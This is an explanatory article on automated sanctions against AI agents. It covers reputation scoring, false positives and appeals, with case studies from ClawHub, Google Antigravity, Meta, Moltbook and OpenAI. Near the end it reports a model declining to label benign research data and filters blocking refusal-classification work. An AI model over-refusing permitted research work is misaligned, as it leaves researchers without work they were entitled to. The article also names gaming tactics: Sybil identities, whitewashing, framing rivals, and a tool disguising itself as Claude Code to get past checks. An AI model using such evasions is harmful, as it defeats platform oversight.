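# How automated sanctions against AI agents misfire, get gamed or get weaponized

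## What are automated sanctions against AI agents, and how do they work?

An automated sanction is a penalty that a rule applies without a human decision in the individual case. It can range from a lower place in search results to a permanent ban. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that acts through tools, accounts or payments with little step-by-step human direction. An agent may book flights for a traveller, publish software or pay another agent to do part of a job. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

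Many of these rules rely on a reputation score, a number that summarises an agent's recorded conduct and that others use to decide how to treat it. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) explained that auction sites such as eBay needed such scores because, when an online deal between strangers goes wrong, it is often unclear which jurisdiction applies, and legal action often costs more than the goods. A public record helps the next buyer avoid a bad seller and gives sellers a reason to behave. The same argument applies to an agent that sells a service for a few cents.

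### Who applies them, and why

Marketplaces sanction the accounts that sell or publish on them. ClawHub, the marketplace for add-on skills for agents running OpenClaw software, can hide a listing, restrict publishing or ban a publisher, according to OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage*. Model providers, the companies that run the AI models agents depend on, sanction customer accounts. OpenAI issues warnings, suspends accounts temporarily and closes them permanently. When a provider closes an account, every agent using that account loses its model.

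Many websites use Cloudflare to filter their traffic. According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, the company scores requests from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (almost certainly human), and site owners write rules that block, challenge or allow requests based on the score. The payment network Visa lets merchants recognise the agents it has approved. An approved agent signs its request with a cryptographic key, and the merchant checks the signature against Visa's registry, as VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* describes.

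Agents can also judge one another. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a proposed standard for registering agents and posting feedback about them on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. According to *AgentValve* (2026), its registries have been live on the main Ethereum network since January 2026. A buying agent can look up a seller's score there and pay or refuse with no person involved on either side. *AgentValve* warns against turning the score directly into a payment decision, because the score doesn't limit how much the buyer risks.

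The usual reason for leaving such decisions to rules is volume. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day, up from the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). These figures cover all kinds of accounts, not only those used by agents, and do not separate bans imposed by a rule from bans decided by a person. Having a person review each ban for one minute would take about 130 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. Ten minutes each would take about 1,300 people, which a large company could afford.

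No such choice exists for web traffic. Cloudflare handles billions of requests a day, and its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said in June 2026 that bot traffic had overtaken human traffic, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls*. Each request needs an answer while the visitor waits. Speed also matters in marketplaces, because users can keep installing a malicious listing until it is removed. Fast removal protects later users even if, as some critics argue, no penalty can deter a program.

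### Identity and events

Before a platform can punish anyone, it needs an identity to attach a record to. In a marketplace this is usually a publisher's account, and on the web it may be a cryptographic signature. Cloudflare requires the bots and agents on its verified list to identify themselves honestly, for example by a signature or a published list of network addresses, and not to abuse the access this gives them. They must follow a site's instructions to crawlers and keep their request rates reasonable.

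An identity of this kind can cover many people. In *The age of agents*, Cloudflare's Lee introduced "signed agents", such as ChatGPT agent, which individual users direct but which run on a shared remote browser. The company that operates the browser signs the requests, so a website can tell which service sent the visitor but not which user gave the order. Cryptography alone does not solve this, because a public key proves control of a key pair, not which user is responsible or which code was running (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, 2026). *Tempting the Agent* (2026) makes a similar point in economic terms, noting that an agent's visible identity need not have a lasting tie to a person or organisation that can be held to account. Deciding which agent or principal is responsible for an act is called attribution, and any mistake the platform makes here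 affects every later step.

A platform may then log events such as complaints, customer ratings, failed payments, security scan results, or requests that its filters classify as violations. How it groups these events matters as much as which ones it logs. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, API customers, who connect their own software to the model, receive warnings when violations across the whole account reach certain thresholds. If a firm runs twenty agents on one account, a single bad agent can therefore bring a warning on all twenty.

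Logs are also incomplete. Jøsang and Ismail observed that many people leave no feedback and that negative feedback is hard to elicit. When feedback exists but is misleading, the Ethereum standard offers a partial remedy by letting anyone append a response to a rating. For example, an agent can attach evidence that it refunded an unhappy client.

### Three common scores

The simplest score is the mean rating:

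mean rating = sum of all ratings / number of ratings

The draft text of the Ethereum standard provides for summarizing an agent's ratings as an average and a count. An agent with ratings of 100, 100, 90 and 30 has an average of 320 / 4 = 80 and a count of 4. The count matters because one rating of 100 and a thousand ratings of 100 produce the same average.

A rate-based score divides bad events by all events:

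rate = bad events / all events

An agent that sends 2,000 messages and draws 6 complaints has a complaint rate of 6 / 2,000 = 0.3%. A single complaint changes the rate much more when an agent has sent few messages. One complaint in the first 20 messages gives a rate of 5%, more than sixteen times as high.

The Beta reputation score deals with thin records directly. Jøsang and Ismail define its expected value as

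expected value = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

where "good" and "bad" count the favourable and unfavourable events. Their own example has seven good outcomes and one bad one, which gives 8 / 10 = 0.8. The added numbers work as if every newcomer arrived with one good and one bad event already on file, so an agent with no history scores 1/2. Underneath lies the beta distribution from statistics, a curve showing how plausible each possible long-run share of good outcomes is, given the evidence so far. The score is the average of that curve, and as events accumulate the curve narrows and the two invented events cease to matter.

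The table applies all three scores to the same records, counting a good event as a rating of 100 and a bad one as 0.

| Record | Mean rating | Rate-based score | Beta score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 good, 0 bad | 100 | 0% | 0.67 |
| 7 good, 1 bad | 87.5 | 12.5% | 0.80 |
| 700 good, 100 bad | 87.5 | 12.5% | 0.87 |

The first two measures rank the agent with a single good event highest, while the Beta score ranks it last. This is cautious but a little hard on newcomers, because under a rule that requires a score of 0.8, a new agent needs three clean events before anyone will deal with it.

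Jøsang and Ismail also proposed a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of an event each time a newer one arrives. All events count equally at 1, and only the latest counts at 0. With a factor of 0.5, the record of seven good events and one bad scores 0.50 if the bad event came last and 0.75 if it came first, compared with 0.80 without forgetting. Forgetting lets a reformed agent recover and reveals when a formerly good one has started behaving badly, but it also means that one recent mistake or false accusation can sharply lower an agent's score.

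### Thresholds, penalties and appeals

A score has no effect until someone ties a threshold to a penalty. Cloudflare labels requests with scores from 2 to 29 as likely automated and those from 30 upwards as likely human, so a site owner might block everything under 30. But the score measures whether a program sent the request and does not measure harm. Lee reported that Cloudflare's own remote browser service always received a score of 1. A rule against low scores will shut out honest agents unless the site owner also exempts verified ones. Cloudflare also retrains its model frequently and warns customers that scores can shift as a result, so an agent can fall below the threshold even when neither its behaviour nor the site's rule has changed.

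Penalties range from mild to severe. The mildest is a lower marketplace ranking for an agent or its listing, which the principal may never notice. A warning is the next step and leaves access intact. A website can also refuse a single request or require the visitor to pass a test first. A hold is more severe, because the platform freezes a listing or an account until it has reviewed the case. A suspension shuts the account out for a period. Beyond that, a platform can revoke the credentials that let a program act on the account, or remove the agent from a list of trusted ones. The most severe penalty is a permanent ban. Platforms do not always apply these penalties in order. OpenAI may warn first for some violations, while OpenClaw does not promise a warning for obvious abuse.

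Most large platforms let users appeal, and the appeal is often the first time a person looks at the case. OpenAI puts an appeal link in the notice it sends. Anthropic asks banned users to log in to the banned account and fill out a form there. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11%. In the previous half-year it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3%. Neither figure is an error rate for all bans, because appeals amounted to less than 4% of bans in both periods. Some of the users who didn't appeal had surely broken the rules, but others may have given up or never seen the notice.

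### A worked example: ClawHub

ClawHub's process includes all of these steps. A skill is an add-on that gives an OpenClaw agent a new ability, and the identity that can be sanctioned is the account of the publisher who uploaded it. OpenClaw's rules forbid, among other things, publishing hundreds of listings that hardly anyone uses, inflating download counts with fake accounts, and opening new accounts to get around a ban. A large catalogue is acceptable if the skills differ from one another and real people use them.

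According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub checks signals of publisher "abuse pressure" every day. When the signals reach the threshold for a potential ban, the system can send the publisher an automatic warning with a deadline. If the publisher is still above the threshold at the next eligible scan after the deadline, ClawHub may act against the account automatically. Weaker signals and what OpenClaw calls "bounded temporal" review signals do not trigger automatic enforcement. The policy does not give the formula for abuse pressure or the threshold figure, so publishers cannot calculate how close their accounts are to the threshold.

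The delay between the two scans gives honest publishers time to clean up, and a publisher with a one-day spike, for instance from a burst of legitimate uploads, need not lose their account. Dishonest publishers get the same time, which is a reasonable tradeoff for spam but a poor one for malware. That may be why ClawHub reserves the right to skip the warning and can place a dangerous listing on hold at once.

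A ban affects more than the offending skill. According to Tessl's *clawhub moderation*, a copy of the guide for ClawHub's staff, a ban revokes the publisher's access tokens and hides all of the publisher's skills and comments. Lifting the ban restores the skills it hid but not the tokens, so any automated publishing that relied on them will not work until the publisher sets up new ones. A banned publisher can still use an appeal form.

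The process punishes the publisher's account rather than an agent. ClawHub's rule treats publishers alike, whether they are a person, a company or someone who lets an agent do the uploading. Agents that use the skills receive no penalty, though they and their principals lose a source of tools. Model providers also mostly sanction accounts, so "suspending an agent" often means suspending whoever pays for it.

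### Misfiring, gaming and weaponizing

A sanction misfires when it unintentionally hits an innocent party. On June 5, 2026, OpenAI announced that a fault had mistakenly suspended some user accounts. Service recovered after 2 hours and 42 minutes, according to Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026). Rules that work as designed can also misfire. According to Visa's *From bot to buyer*, purchases by agents often match the patterns that older fraud systems block. An innocent agent that a system flags or punishes as an offender is a false positive.

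Gaming is the opposite error, in which an offender deliberately manipulates the record to escape a sanction. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built by praising each other and making honest sales beforehand. Software projects now face a version of this. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, the maintainers describe people who duplicated other contributors' proposed code changes, a way to manipulate the contribution history that others read as a sign of trust. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent identities. Dilution means adding harmless events to lower a rate-based score, and whitewashing means dropping a punished identity and returning under a new name.

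An automated sanction is weaponized when someone uses it to harm an innocent party. In a framing attack, the attacker makes that party look guilty through false reports, planted evidence or impersonation, and the rule then penalizes it automatically. A rival is the obvious suspect, especially where reports alone can take a product down, as they could under ClawHub's earlier rule for hiding reported skills. An attacker can also trigger a sanction without lying to the platform. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* lists an attacker's takeover of a service's network addresses among the breaches that remove the service from the global allowlist. Removal protects websites, because the addresses no longer show who is calling, but it also penalizes the operator who suffered the break-in. A competitor could therefore break in to get the service delisted.

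## Why do accurate detectors still suspend innocent agents?

Most misfires happen without an attacker or a software fault. When offenders are rare, even a detector that is right 99 times in 100 can flag more innocent agents than guilty ones, because there are far more innocent agents for it to misjudge. The share of all agents that are offenders is the base rate, and the share of flagged agents that are offenders is the detector's precision. A low base rate lowers precision.

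### A worked example

Suppose a marketplace hosts 100,000 agents, of which 0.5% are abusive. Its detector catches 95% of the abusive agents and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Innocent | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |
| Total | 1,470 | 98,530 | 100,000 |

Precision is 475 / 1,470, or about 32%, so if the marketplace suspends every flagged agent, about two in three suspensions are false positives. The detector still classified 98,980 agents correctly, or about 99% of them. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a detector that never flagged anyone would be 99.5% accurate.

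The general formula is

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, d is the share of offenders the detector catches, and f is the false positive rate, meaning the share of innocent agents it wrongly flags. Catching more offenders barely helps. If the detector caught all 500, precision would rise only to 33%. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 83%.

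The base rate matters just as much. With the same detector, precision is 83% if 5% of agents are abusive and 9% if only 0.1% are. Once a marketplace drives out most of its abusers, the same rule will therefore suspend mostly innocent agents. Laboratory results can mislead for the same reason. This detector's precision would be 99% on a test set with equal numbers of abusive and innocent agents.

### Testing every day

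Platforms usually check an agent more than once. ClawHub, for example, scans its publishers daily. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent agents each day, and each day's errors are independent. The chance that an innocent agent gets through a year without a flag is 0.999^365, or about 0.69. About 31% of innocent agents, or some 30,400 in the marketplace above, would therefore receive at least one false flag. Lowering that share to 1% would require a daily error rate of about one in 36,000.

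Running several detectors at once also increases the share of innocent conversations that get flagged. According to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic can run several classifiers on a conversation simultaneously, each for a particular type of harm. If ten classifiers each wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent conversations, and their errors were independent, together they would flag about 1%.

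In practice, a detector's errors are seldom independent. An agent that trips a rule because it runs on a timer will trip it again the next day. In the extreme case, the same 0.1% of innocent agents fail every day, and the number of innocent agents flagged in a year falls from 30,400 to about 100. If the platform restores each agent before the next scan, there are still about 36,000 false flags, but those 100 agents receive all of them. They can hardly use the platform, and winning an appeal helps them only briefly.

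A second check may not help either. If two tests each had a 1% false positive rate and were independent, only 0.01% of innocent agents would fail both, but if both tests react to the timer, the figure stays close to 1%. The same problem arises when an appeal reviewer relies on the signal that caused the suspension.

Errors can also strike many agents on the same day. An average of 0.1% a day might mean 364 clean days and one day on which the system flags 36.5% of innocent agents. OpenAI's faulty suspensions of June 5, 2026 were clustered in this way and shared a single cause. Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026) lists the command-line tool and programming interface of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, among the affected components. OpenAI announced that it had restored account access three hours after it declared the services recovered. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a similar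 fault, a bug that more than doubled the company's false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. Neither a yearly average nor a test on an ordinary day would reveal such a spike.

### Why honest agents look like abusers

Agents get more than their share of false positives because the signs of automation are also signs of several kinds of abuse.

Scheduled runs are the clearest example. In *Appeal — Antigravity 403 ToS suspension*, a user of Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, says that scripts on a private server ran the official program a handful of times a day, plus one daily health check. The user concedes that this can look like forbidden access through an outside tool, and stopped the scheduled runs in June 2026.

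New login patterns can also get innocent agents suspended. When an owner hands an account to an agent, the platform may see a new device log in from a new place and stay active all night, just as it might if a thief had stolen the password.

Network addresses are weaker evidence than they seem. An agent in a rented data centre may share an address with strangers, some of them abusive. Other users change address often. In *Appeal Regarding False Positive ToS Flag on Developer Account*, the Antigravity user asd_qi guessed that a suspension was caused by the local proxy needed for a stable connection to Google. Google staff did not confirm this in the thread.

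Speed is more useful for telling programs from people than for telling good programs from bad ones. VentureBeat described agents that write, test and repair code in loops overnight. A reseller who splits one subscription among many customers can generate the same volume.

Many agents also declare no identity of their own. An agent that uses its owner's login looks like the owner, and so does an impostor using that login. Some tools disguise themselves on purpose. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, sent Anthropic's servers information that made it look like Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, so that users could run it on a flat-rate subscription. Anthropic deliberately blocked this in January 2026 by tightening its checks, but acknowledged that its abuse filters had also banned some accounts in error. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee later said the company had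 lifted all known bans from the incident.

Legitimate work can also resemble an attack. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号*, an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), describes a security researcher whom OpenAI banned for "Cyber Abuse" after some reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from the finished product). OpenAI restored the account after 11 days, apologised and said it had never prohibited reverse engineering. The article also reports users' claims that a wave of OpenAI bans on November 8, 2026 hit shared accounts and accounts from low-price countries hardest. OpenAI had not commented, so these claims are only users' suspicions.

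All of these signals are of some use, since a signal helps as long as it is more common among abusers than among innocent agents. But they become less useful as honest owners automate more of their work. If the detector in the marketplace example began to flag 5% of innocent agents instead of 1%, because more of them ran on timers, its precision would fall from 32% to under 9% without any change to the software.

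### Meta's filter and Meta's agent

In early November 2026, Meta disabled the Facebook pages of Joe Thomas, who runs an epoxy countertop business in South Carolina. Thomas had given access to the pages to Baby Mia, an agent he runs on Muse, Meta's own AI product. According to *A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta* (Koebler, 2026), Meta's content moderation suspected that the agent was a hacker. Thomas advertises only through Facebook, and he says new enquiries stopped during the week or so that the pages were down.

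Baby Mia then wrote to journalists, lawyers, regulators and the office of Senator Tim Scott. After Scott's office stepped in, a Meta employee contacted Thomas, and he soon got his pages back. He is suing Meta for $75,000 and, in his complaint, values his lost work at $25,000 or more.

Court papers and a release form from the senator's office support the outline of this story. The reason for the suspension is less certain because it rests on Thomas's account and Koebler's reporting. The agent had been posting AI-generated videos, and a filter reacting to those could have triggered the same suspension. If the hacker explanation is right, though, the filter correctly detected that someone other than the owner had begun to operate the account, but it had no record that the owner had agreed. Meta was unusually well placed to have that record because it supplied the agent.

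### Google's Antigravity suspensions

Many of the accounts that Google suspended from Antigravity in February 2026 had broken its rules. Some subscribers, including people paying $250 a month, had given OpenClaw their Antigravity login credentials to run their agents on the same subscription. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Google cut them off without warning emails. Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, said a surge in usage had hurt service for other customers. Google had blocked accounts where most of the activity, in many cases over 90%, came from outside the product.

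Some users on Google's developer forum admit they broke the terms. In *$250/mo Ultra Subscriber Banned Without Warning*, one customer says they connected OpenClaw "just to try it out" and did not know this was forbidden. The detector was right about what these users did. They object to the lack of warning and the severity of the penalty, and some object that the terms did not mention OpenClaw by name.

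Others deny using any outside tool. The users in *Appeal for Account Suspension*, *Gemini API 403 error after service suspension* and *Gemini cli 403 PERMISSION_DENIED error* claim to have used only official channels. *False Positive ToS Restriction Appeal* contains the most detailed denial, including terminal output that shows no sign of OpenClaw, OpenCode or a proxy. That output dates from after the suspension, so it cannot rule out earlier use. The user also ran Claude Code by hand alongside Google's tools, and suspected that Google's system had misread the combination. Access later returned without an explanation.

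Users who had broken the terms would also have good reason to post these denials. On February 27, Google announced that it would restore everyone it had restricted for using third-party tools, after earlier mentioning only "eligible" users. Staff on the forum described a system-wide automated unban. A restored account is therefore not evidence that its owner was innocent. Google kept the rule and named Claude Code, OpenClaw and OpenCode as tools that users may not use with an Antigravity login. The episode shows that Google thought the penalty, or the way it had applied it, was wrong. It remains unknown how many of the suspended users had followed the terms.

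Users and Google also disagree about how far the suspensions reached. Mohan said people lost access only to Antigravity, but some reported losing their entire Google accounts. One forum user who had tested OpenClaw on a separate project says Google froze all their cloud projects, including the backups.

On December 1, 2026, Google changed its terms. Sharma (2026), in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*, reports that users who violate them can now lose access only to Antigravity, and can appeal. The new terms also permit some uses whose status had been unclear, such as running Antigravity as a subagent inside another coding tool. When a platform permits something it used to punish, a detector that isn't updated will keep flagging users who no longer break the rules.

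### A Google account locked by mistake

On November 28, 2026, a developer named Noah posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account. He said it happened while he was trying to pass an identity check that Antigravity required, and many developers concluded that they could lose their email by using Google's AI tools. Google restored the account within a day and said the suspension was "a mistake on our part" and had "nothing to do with AI usage" (Sharma, *A Google account ban just went viral*, 2026). It blamed automated systems that look for signs of account hijacking or abuse. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also ruled out Antigravity usage as the cause (IANS, *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity*, 2026).

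Google's ban of Noah's account is the clearest false positive among the cases described here because Google admitted the mistake, although it was not punishing an agent. The notice to Noah said the account appeared to belong to a group of accounts used to break Google's rules, and that a program might have created it, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake*. Noah attributed the ban to activating a trial after leaving the account idle for a long time. Accounts that fraudsters register in bulk and start using later behave in much the same way, as would an honest owner's long-unused spare account if the owner gave it to an agent.

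A second complaint spread over the same weekend, and many people confused the two. Ed Andersen, another developer, said that Google froze his payments account after he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone, and that the freeze also affected his advertising income and YouTube earnings. He did not claim to have lost his whole Google account, and Google's admission was about Noah's suspension, not Andersen's freeze. Sharma points out that Noah had a viral post and a contact at Google DeepMind, while most people have only the appeal form.

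### Moltbook's test for AI

Moltbook, a social network for agents, uses a test that a program without an AI model should fail. When an agent submits a post, the reply can contain a code and a puzzle that the agent has to answer. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, MagnaCapax contested a one-day suspension for failing to answer such a puzzle. The account posted through scripts that sent a fixed request and checked whether it had succeeded, but had no step for reading a puzzle.

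The suspension followed the letter of the rule, but whether it fit the rule's purpose depends on who wrote the posts. If a model wrote them and the script only delivered them, Moltbook suspended a real agent because of how it submitted its posts. If the script did everything, Moltbook caught the sort of account that the challenge seems designed to keep out. MagnaCapax's appeal describes only the delivery, so it doesn't show who wrote the posts. In it, MagnaCapax asks where Moltbook documents the challenge, which suggests that the operator learned of the requirement by breaking it. A one-day penalty for a first offence is a sensible response to that kind of mistake.

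In another appeal, *Suspension Appeal*, How1337ItIs accepted the blame for a second offence. The operator had been sending raw requests, and rebuilt the agent so that a Gemini model solved the puzzles. The sanction did some good here, although a spammer could make the same change.

### What ban and appeal figures can measure

Readers might expect public statistics to show how common such errors are. The table compares the latest totals, from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), with those Anthropic published for the three earlier half-years.

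| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per 100 appeals | Reversals per 10,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4 | 14 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 14 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3 | 12 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11 | 37 |

The last figure, 0.37%, is at best an estimate of the share of bans that were wrong, because it divides by the number of bans. It is not a false positive rate, which divides wrongly banned accounts by all innocent accounts, including those that were never banned. In the marketplace example, the false positive rate is 1%, while 68% of bans are wrong.

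The share of bans reversed on appeal is a poor estimate of the share that were wrongful, because only people who appeal can win. Suppose that 3.5% of the 995 innocent agents banned in the marketplace appealed, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's banned users do, and that all of them succeeded. There would be 35 reversals out of 1,470 bans, or 2.4%, although 68% of the bans were wrongful. Abusers who register accounts in bulk may never appeal, and their bans lower the reversal rate further.

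Appeal outcomes do not prove innocence or guilt. A reviewer may reverse a ban to give a first offender another chance. A ban can also be correct when there was no abuse, because Anthropic's grounds for banning include opening an account from an unsupported location. Reversals rose about 25-fold between late 2025 and early 2026, while bans rose about eightfold. Anthropic's totals are consistent with either more mistakes or more generous reviews.

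Mass errors can also distort appeal statistics. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support* (Madbaron, 2026), an OpenAI customer claims that people who waited after a mass suspension got their accounts back, while those who appealed at once received a final refusal. OpenAI staff replied that this customer's ban came a day before the mass event and that a specialised team had reviewed it manually. The dispute remains unresolved. If the customer is right, the early appellants would count as correctly banned, and the people OpenAI restored in bulk might not count as successful appeals.

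Comparing companies is just as hard. OpenAI reports warnings as suspensions and counts each action separately when one piece of content leads to several, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*.

Measuring precision properly requires reviewing a random sample of all penalties, including those nobody appealed. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers label a sample of the items the company acted on, such as removed posts, and the company uses the labels to estimate the share that broke its rules. Sometimes two people label the same item, and a third settles disagreements. If the marketplace checked 200 of its 1,470 flagged agents this way, reviewers would find about 65 offenders, which gives the correct precision of 32%. Scaling the other 135 up to all 1,470 flags gives about 995 wrongful flags, and dividing those by the 99,500 innocent agents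 gives the false positive rate of 1%. The precision needed to justify a suspension depends on how much harm wrongful suspensions and missed offenders each do.

Meta's results show how far apart the two measures can be. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. Social Media Today reports that precision in the same quarter was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so up to one removal in ten on Facebook, and about one in eight on Instagram, may have been a mistake. These figures cover posts, not accounts. In March 2026, Meta announced that its Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews its moderation decisions, would for the first time examine how it disables accounts.

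## Why are agents punished for content they only pass on?

In the cases so far, platforms judged agents by their own behaviour, such as when they ran or how they logged in. A platform can also suspend an agent for words somebody else wrote. Much of agents' work is relaying, which means passing on, quoting or processing another person's content. Agents summarise inboxes, translate chats, moderate forums and file abuse reports, all of which put hostile text into their traffic. A filter that scans the traffic will record that text against whichever account sent it.

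### One threat, four apparent authors

Suppose a customer emails a shop, "Refund me or I'll burn the place down." The shop's email agent passes the message to a summarising agent run by another company, and that agent sends it to a model provider.

| Where the text arrives | What arrives | Who appears to have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's email agent | The message, with the customer's address | The customer |
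| Summarising agent | A task from the shop's agent, with the message pasted in | The shop |
| Model provider | A request under the summarising company's account | The summarising company |
| Provider's filter on the model's output | "Customer threatens arson unless refunded" | The provider's own model, at the summarising company's request |

Nobody in this chain lied, but the shop's agent dropped the customer's address when it pasted the message, so the text then looked like the work of whoever sent it last. Model interfaces have separate slots for a developer's instructions, a user's message and tool results, but a slot records how text came in, not who wrote it. If the provider closes the summarising company's account, every shop that uses the service loses access, and the customer can go on sending threats.

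Busy relays also collect flags quickly. Suppose a moderation bot checks 5,000 messages a day and 2% of them are abusive. Even a filter that never misjudged a message would flag the bot's account 100 times a day. If the provider suspended accounts after ten violations, it would suspend the bot in about two and a half hours. A better filter wouldn't help, because the provider's mistake is blaming the bot for messages other people wrote. An attacker could cause this on purpose, but ordinary abusive chat is enough.

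### A ban that may have come from a moderation bot

OpenAI closed a developer's ChatGPT account for "child sexual exploitation" around the start of June 2026, judging by the date on a follow-up thread, *How can I reach OpenAI for a final human review* (2026). In *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, the developer, jungwuk, claims to have used ChatGPT only for coding and development. One project was a bot that moderated chats on Discord, a messaging platform, through the developer's ChatGPT login. Its instructions listed what to delete, including sexual content involving children or teenagers. The developer's "strongest suspicion" was that OpenAI's filter had mistaken this list for a violation. If so, the ban resulted from a rule against such content, which had to name the content it prohibited.

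An OpenAI staff member replied that the appropriate team was looking into the case. OpenAI then rejected the appeal and, according to the developer, refused to consider any more. By then jungwuk had a different explanation. A translation tool on the developer's Minecraft server used the same kind of login, and a malicious player's chat message had probably passed through it and looked like the developer's own prompt.

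OpenAI has not said in the thread what it flagged, so both explanations are the developer's guesses. Changing the explanation makes the developer's case weaker, though locked-out users can't look up the request that caused the ban. The developer offered a link to a chat log so that OpenAI could compare it with the time of the flagged request. A match would show that the message came from the game server but not who typed it, since the developer could have joined under a second name. The check would still have been quick, but the thread ends with no sign that OpenAI made it or restored the account.

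Two other users describe related bans, again only from their own side. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter for cybersecurity jobs reports losing an account after pasting in the résumés of candidates who test systems by attacking them. Such résumés are bound to mention attacks. The recruiter lost the appeal and doubts that a person read it. In *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, a company that ran three small demos on its website suspects that someone stole its access key. If so, the company wasn't relaying anything, but OpenAI made the same mistake of attributing someone else's content to the account holder.

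OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (which recognises copies of known files) among the company's detection tools. Blocklists and hash-matching can't distinguish content an agent wrote from content it only passed on. A reasoning model might, if the request contains enough context.

### Using words and mentioning them

Besides penalizing the wrong party, a filter can misclassify the text. Philosophers of language distinguish using words from mentioning them. Someone who says "Vaccines alter your DNA" uses the words to make a claim, while someone who says "The story that vaccines alter your DNA is false" mentions the claim to reject it. A list of banned content likewise only mentions what it bans.

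In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured how often software mistakes mentioning a statement for making it. They tested models that predate the current generation on hateful or false statements paired with counterspeech, meaning replies that argue against them. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words shared by a reply and the original averaged 3.4 words. GPT-4 did best overall, but it mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation.

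They then asked the models whether each reply was itself hateful or false, as a moderator would. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies to hate speech and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation. Perspective, a widely used toxicity filter, wrongly flagged 20% of the replies to hate speech, and a classifier trained to spot fake news flagged 98% of the replies that corrected misinformation. Confusing mention with use seems to explain some of these errors. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies on which it had failed the use-or-mention question and 4.5% of the others.

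GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of corrections that contained quotation marks and 9.8% of those that didn't, even though quotation marks ought to help prevent such errors. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote word for word when the language is especially severe. An agent that carefully quotes its source could therefore be wrongly flagged more often than one that paraphrases.

The researchers also tried teaching GPT-4 the distinction by giving it a definition of use and mention, some examples and an instruction to reason step by step. Wrongful flags fell from 8.9% to 1.6% for hate speech and from 10.2% to 4.2% for misinformation. GPT-4 caught slightly less of the real hate speech (77.6%, down from 80.0%) and real misinformation (89.6%, down from 92.0%). That is a good tradeoff, but a bot that handled 1,000 such replies to hate speech a day would still be wrongly flagged about 16 times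 a day.

Newer filters make the same mistake. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its safety filter sometimes confuses mentioning a sensitive subject with endorsing harm. Some of the apparent errors came from doubtful labels in the test data, so the true error rate is lower than the raw scores suggest. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) ran an offensive-language classifier on counterspeech written by trained staff of non-governmental organisations. Even these replies scored high for offensiveness, probably because a reply has to restate the claim it answers.

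AI safety filters also partly agree with plain word lists about what to flag. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three filters with a word blocklist using kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Two filters scored about 0.50 against the blocklist and the third, Llama Guard, scored 0.25. Some agreement is natural, since abusive messages often contain abusive words. Llama Guard also agreed only weakly with the other two filters (0.34 and 0.30), so whether an agent gets flagged for relaying a message depends partly on which filter its provider chose.

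Researchers who use models to label harmful text are sometimes blocked because of the text they submit. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a test of how often models refuse harmful requests in English and Somali, a Claude model was given 800 responses to sort into refusals, compliance and unclear cases. It declined to label 34, or 4.25%. A Somali-speaking author then labelled those by hand and found 14 refusals, 17 unclear responses and only 3 in which a model had given harmful help. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a provider's content filter likewise blocked some requests from researchers who were only classifying refusals. These blocks left the researchers with some manual work. If a provider counted each block as a strike against the account, a single labelling job could end in a ban.

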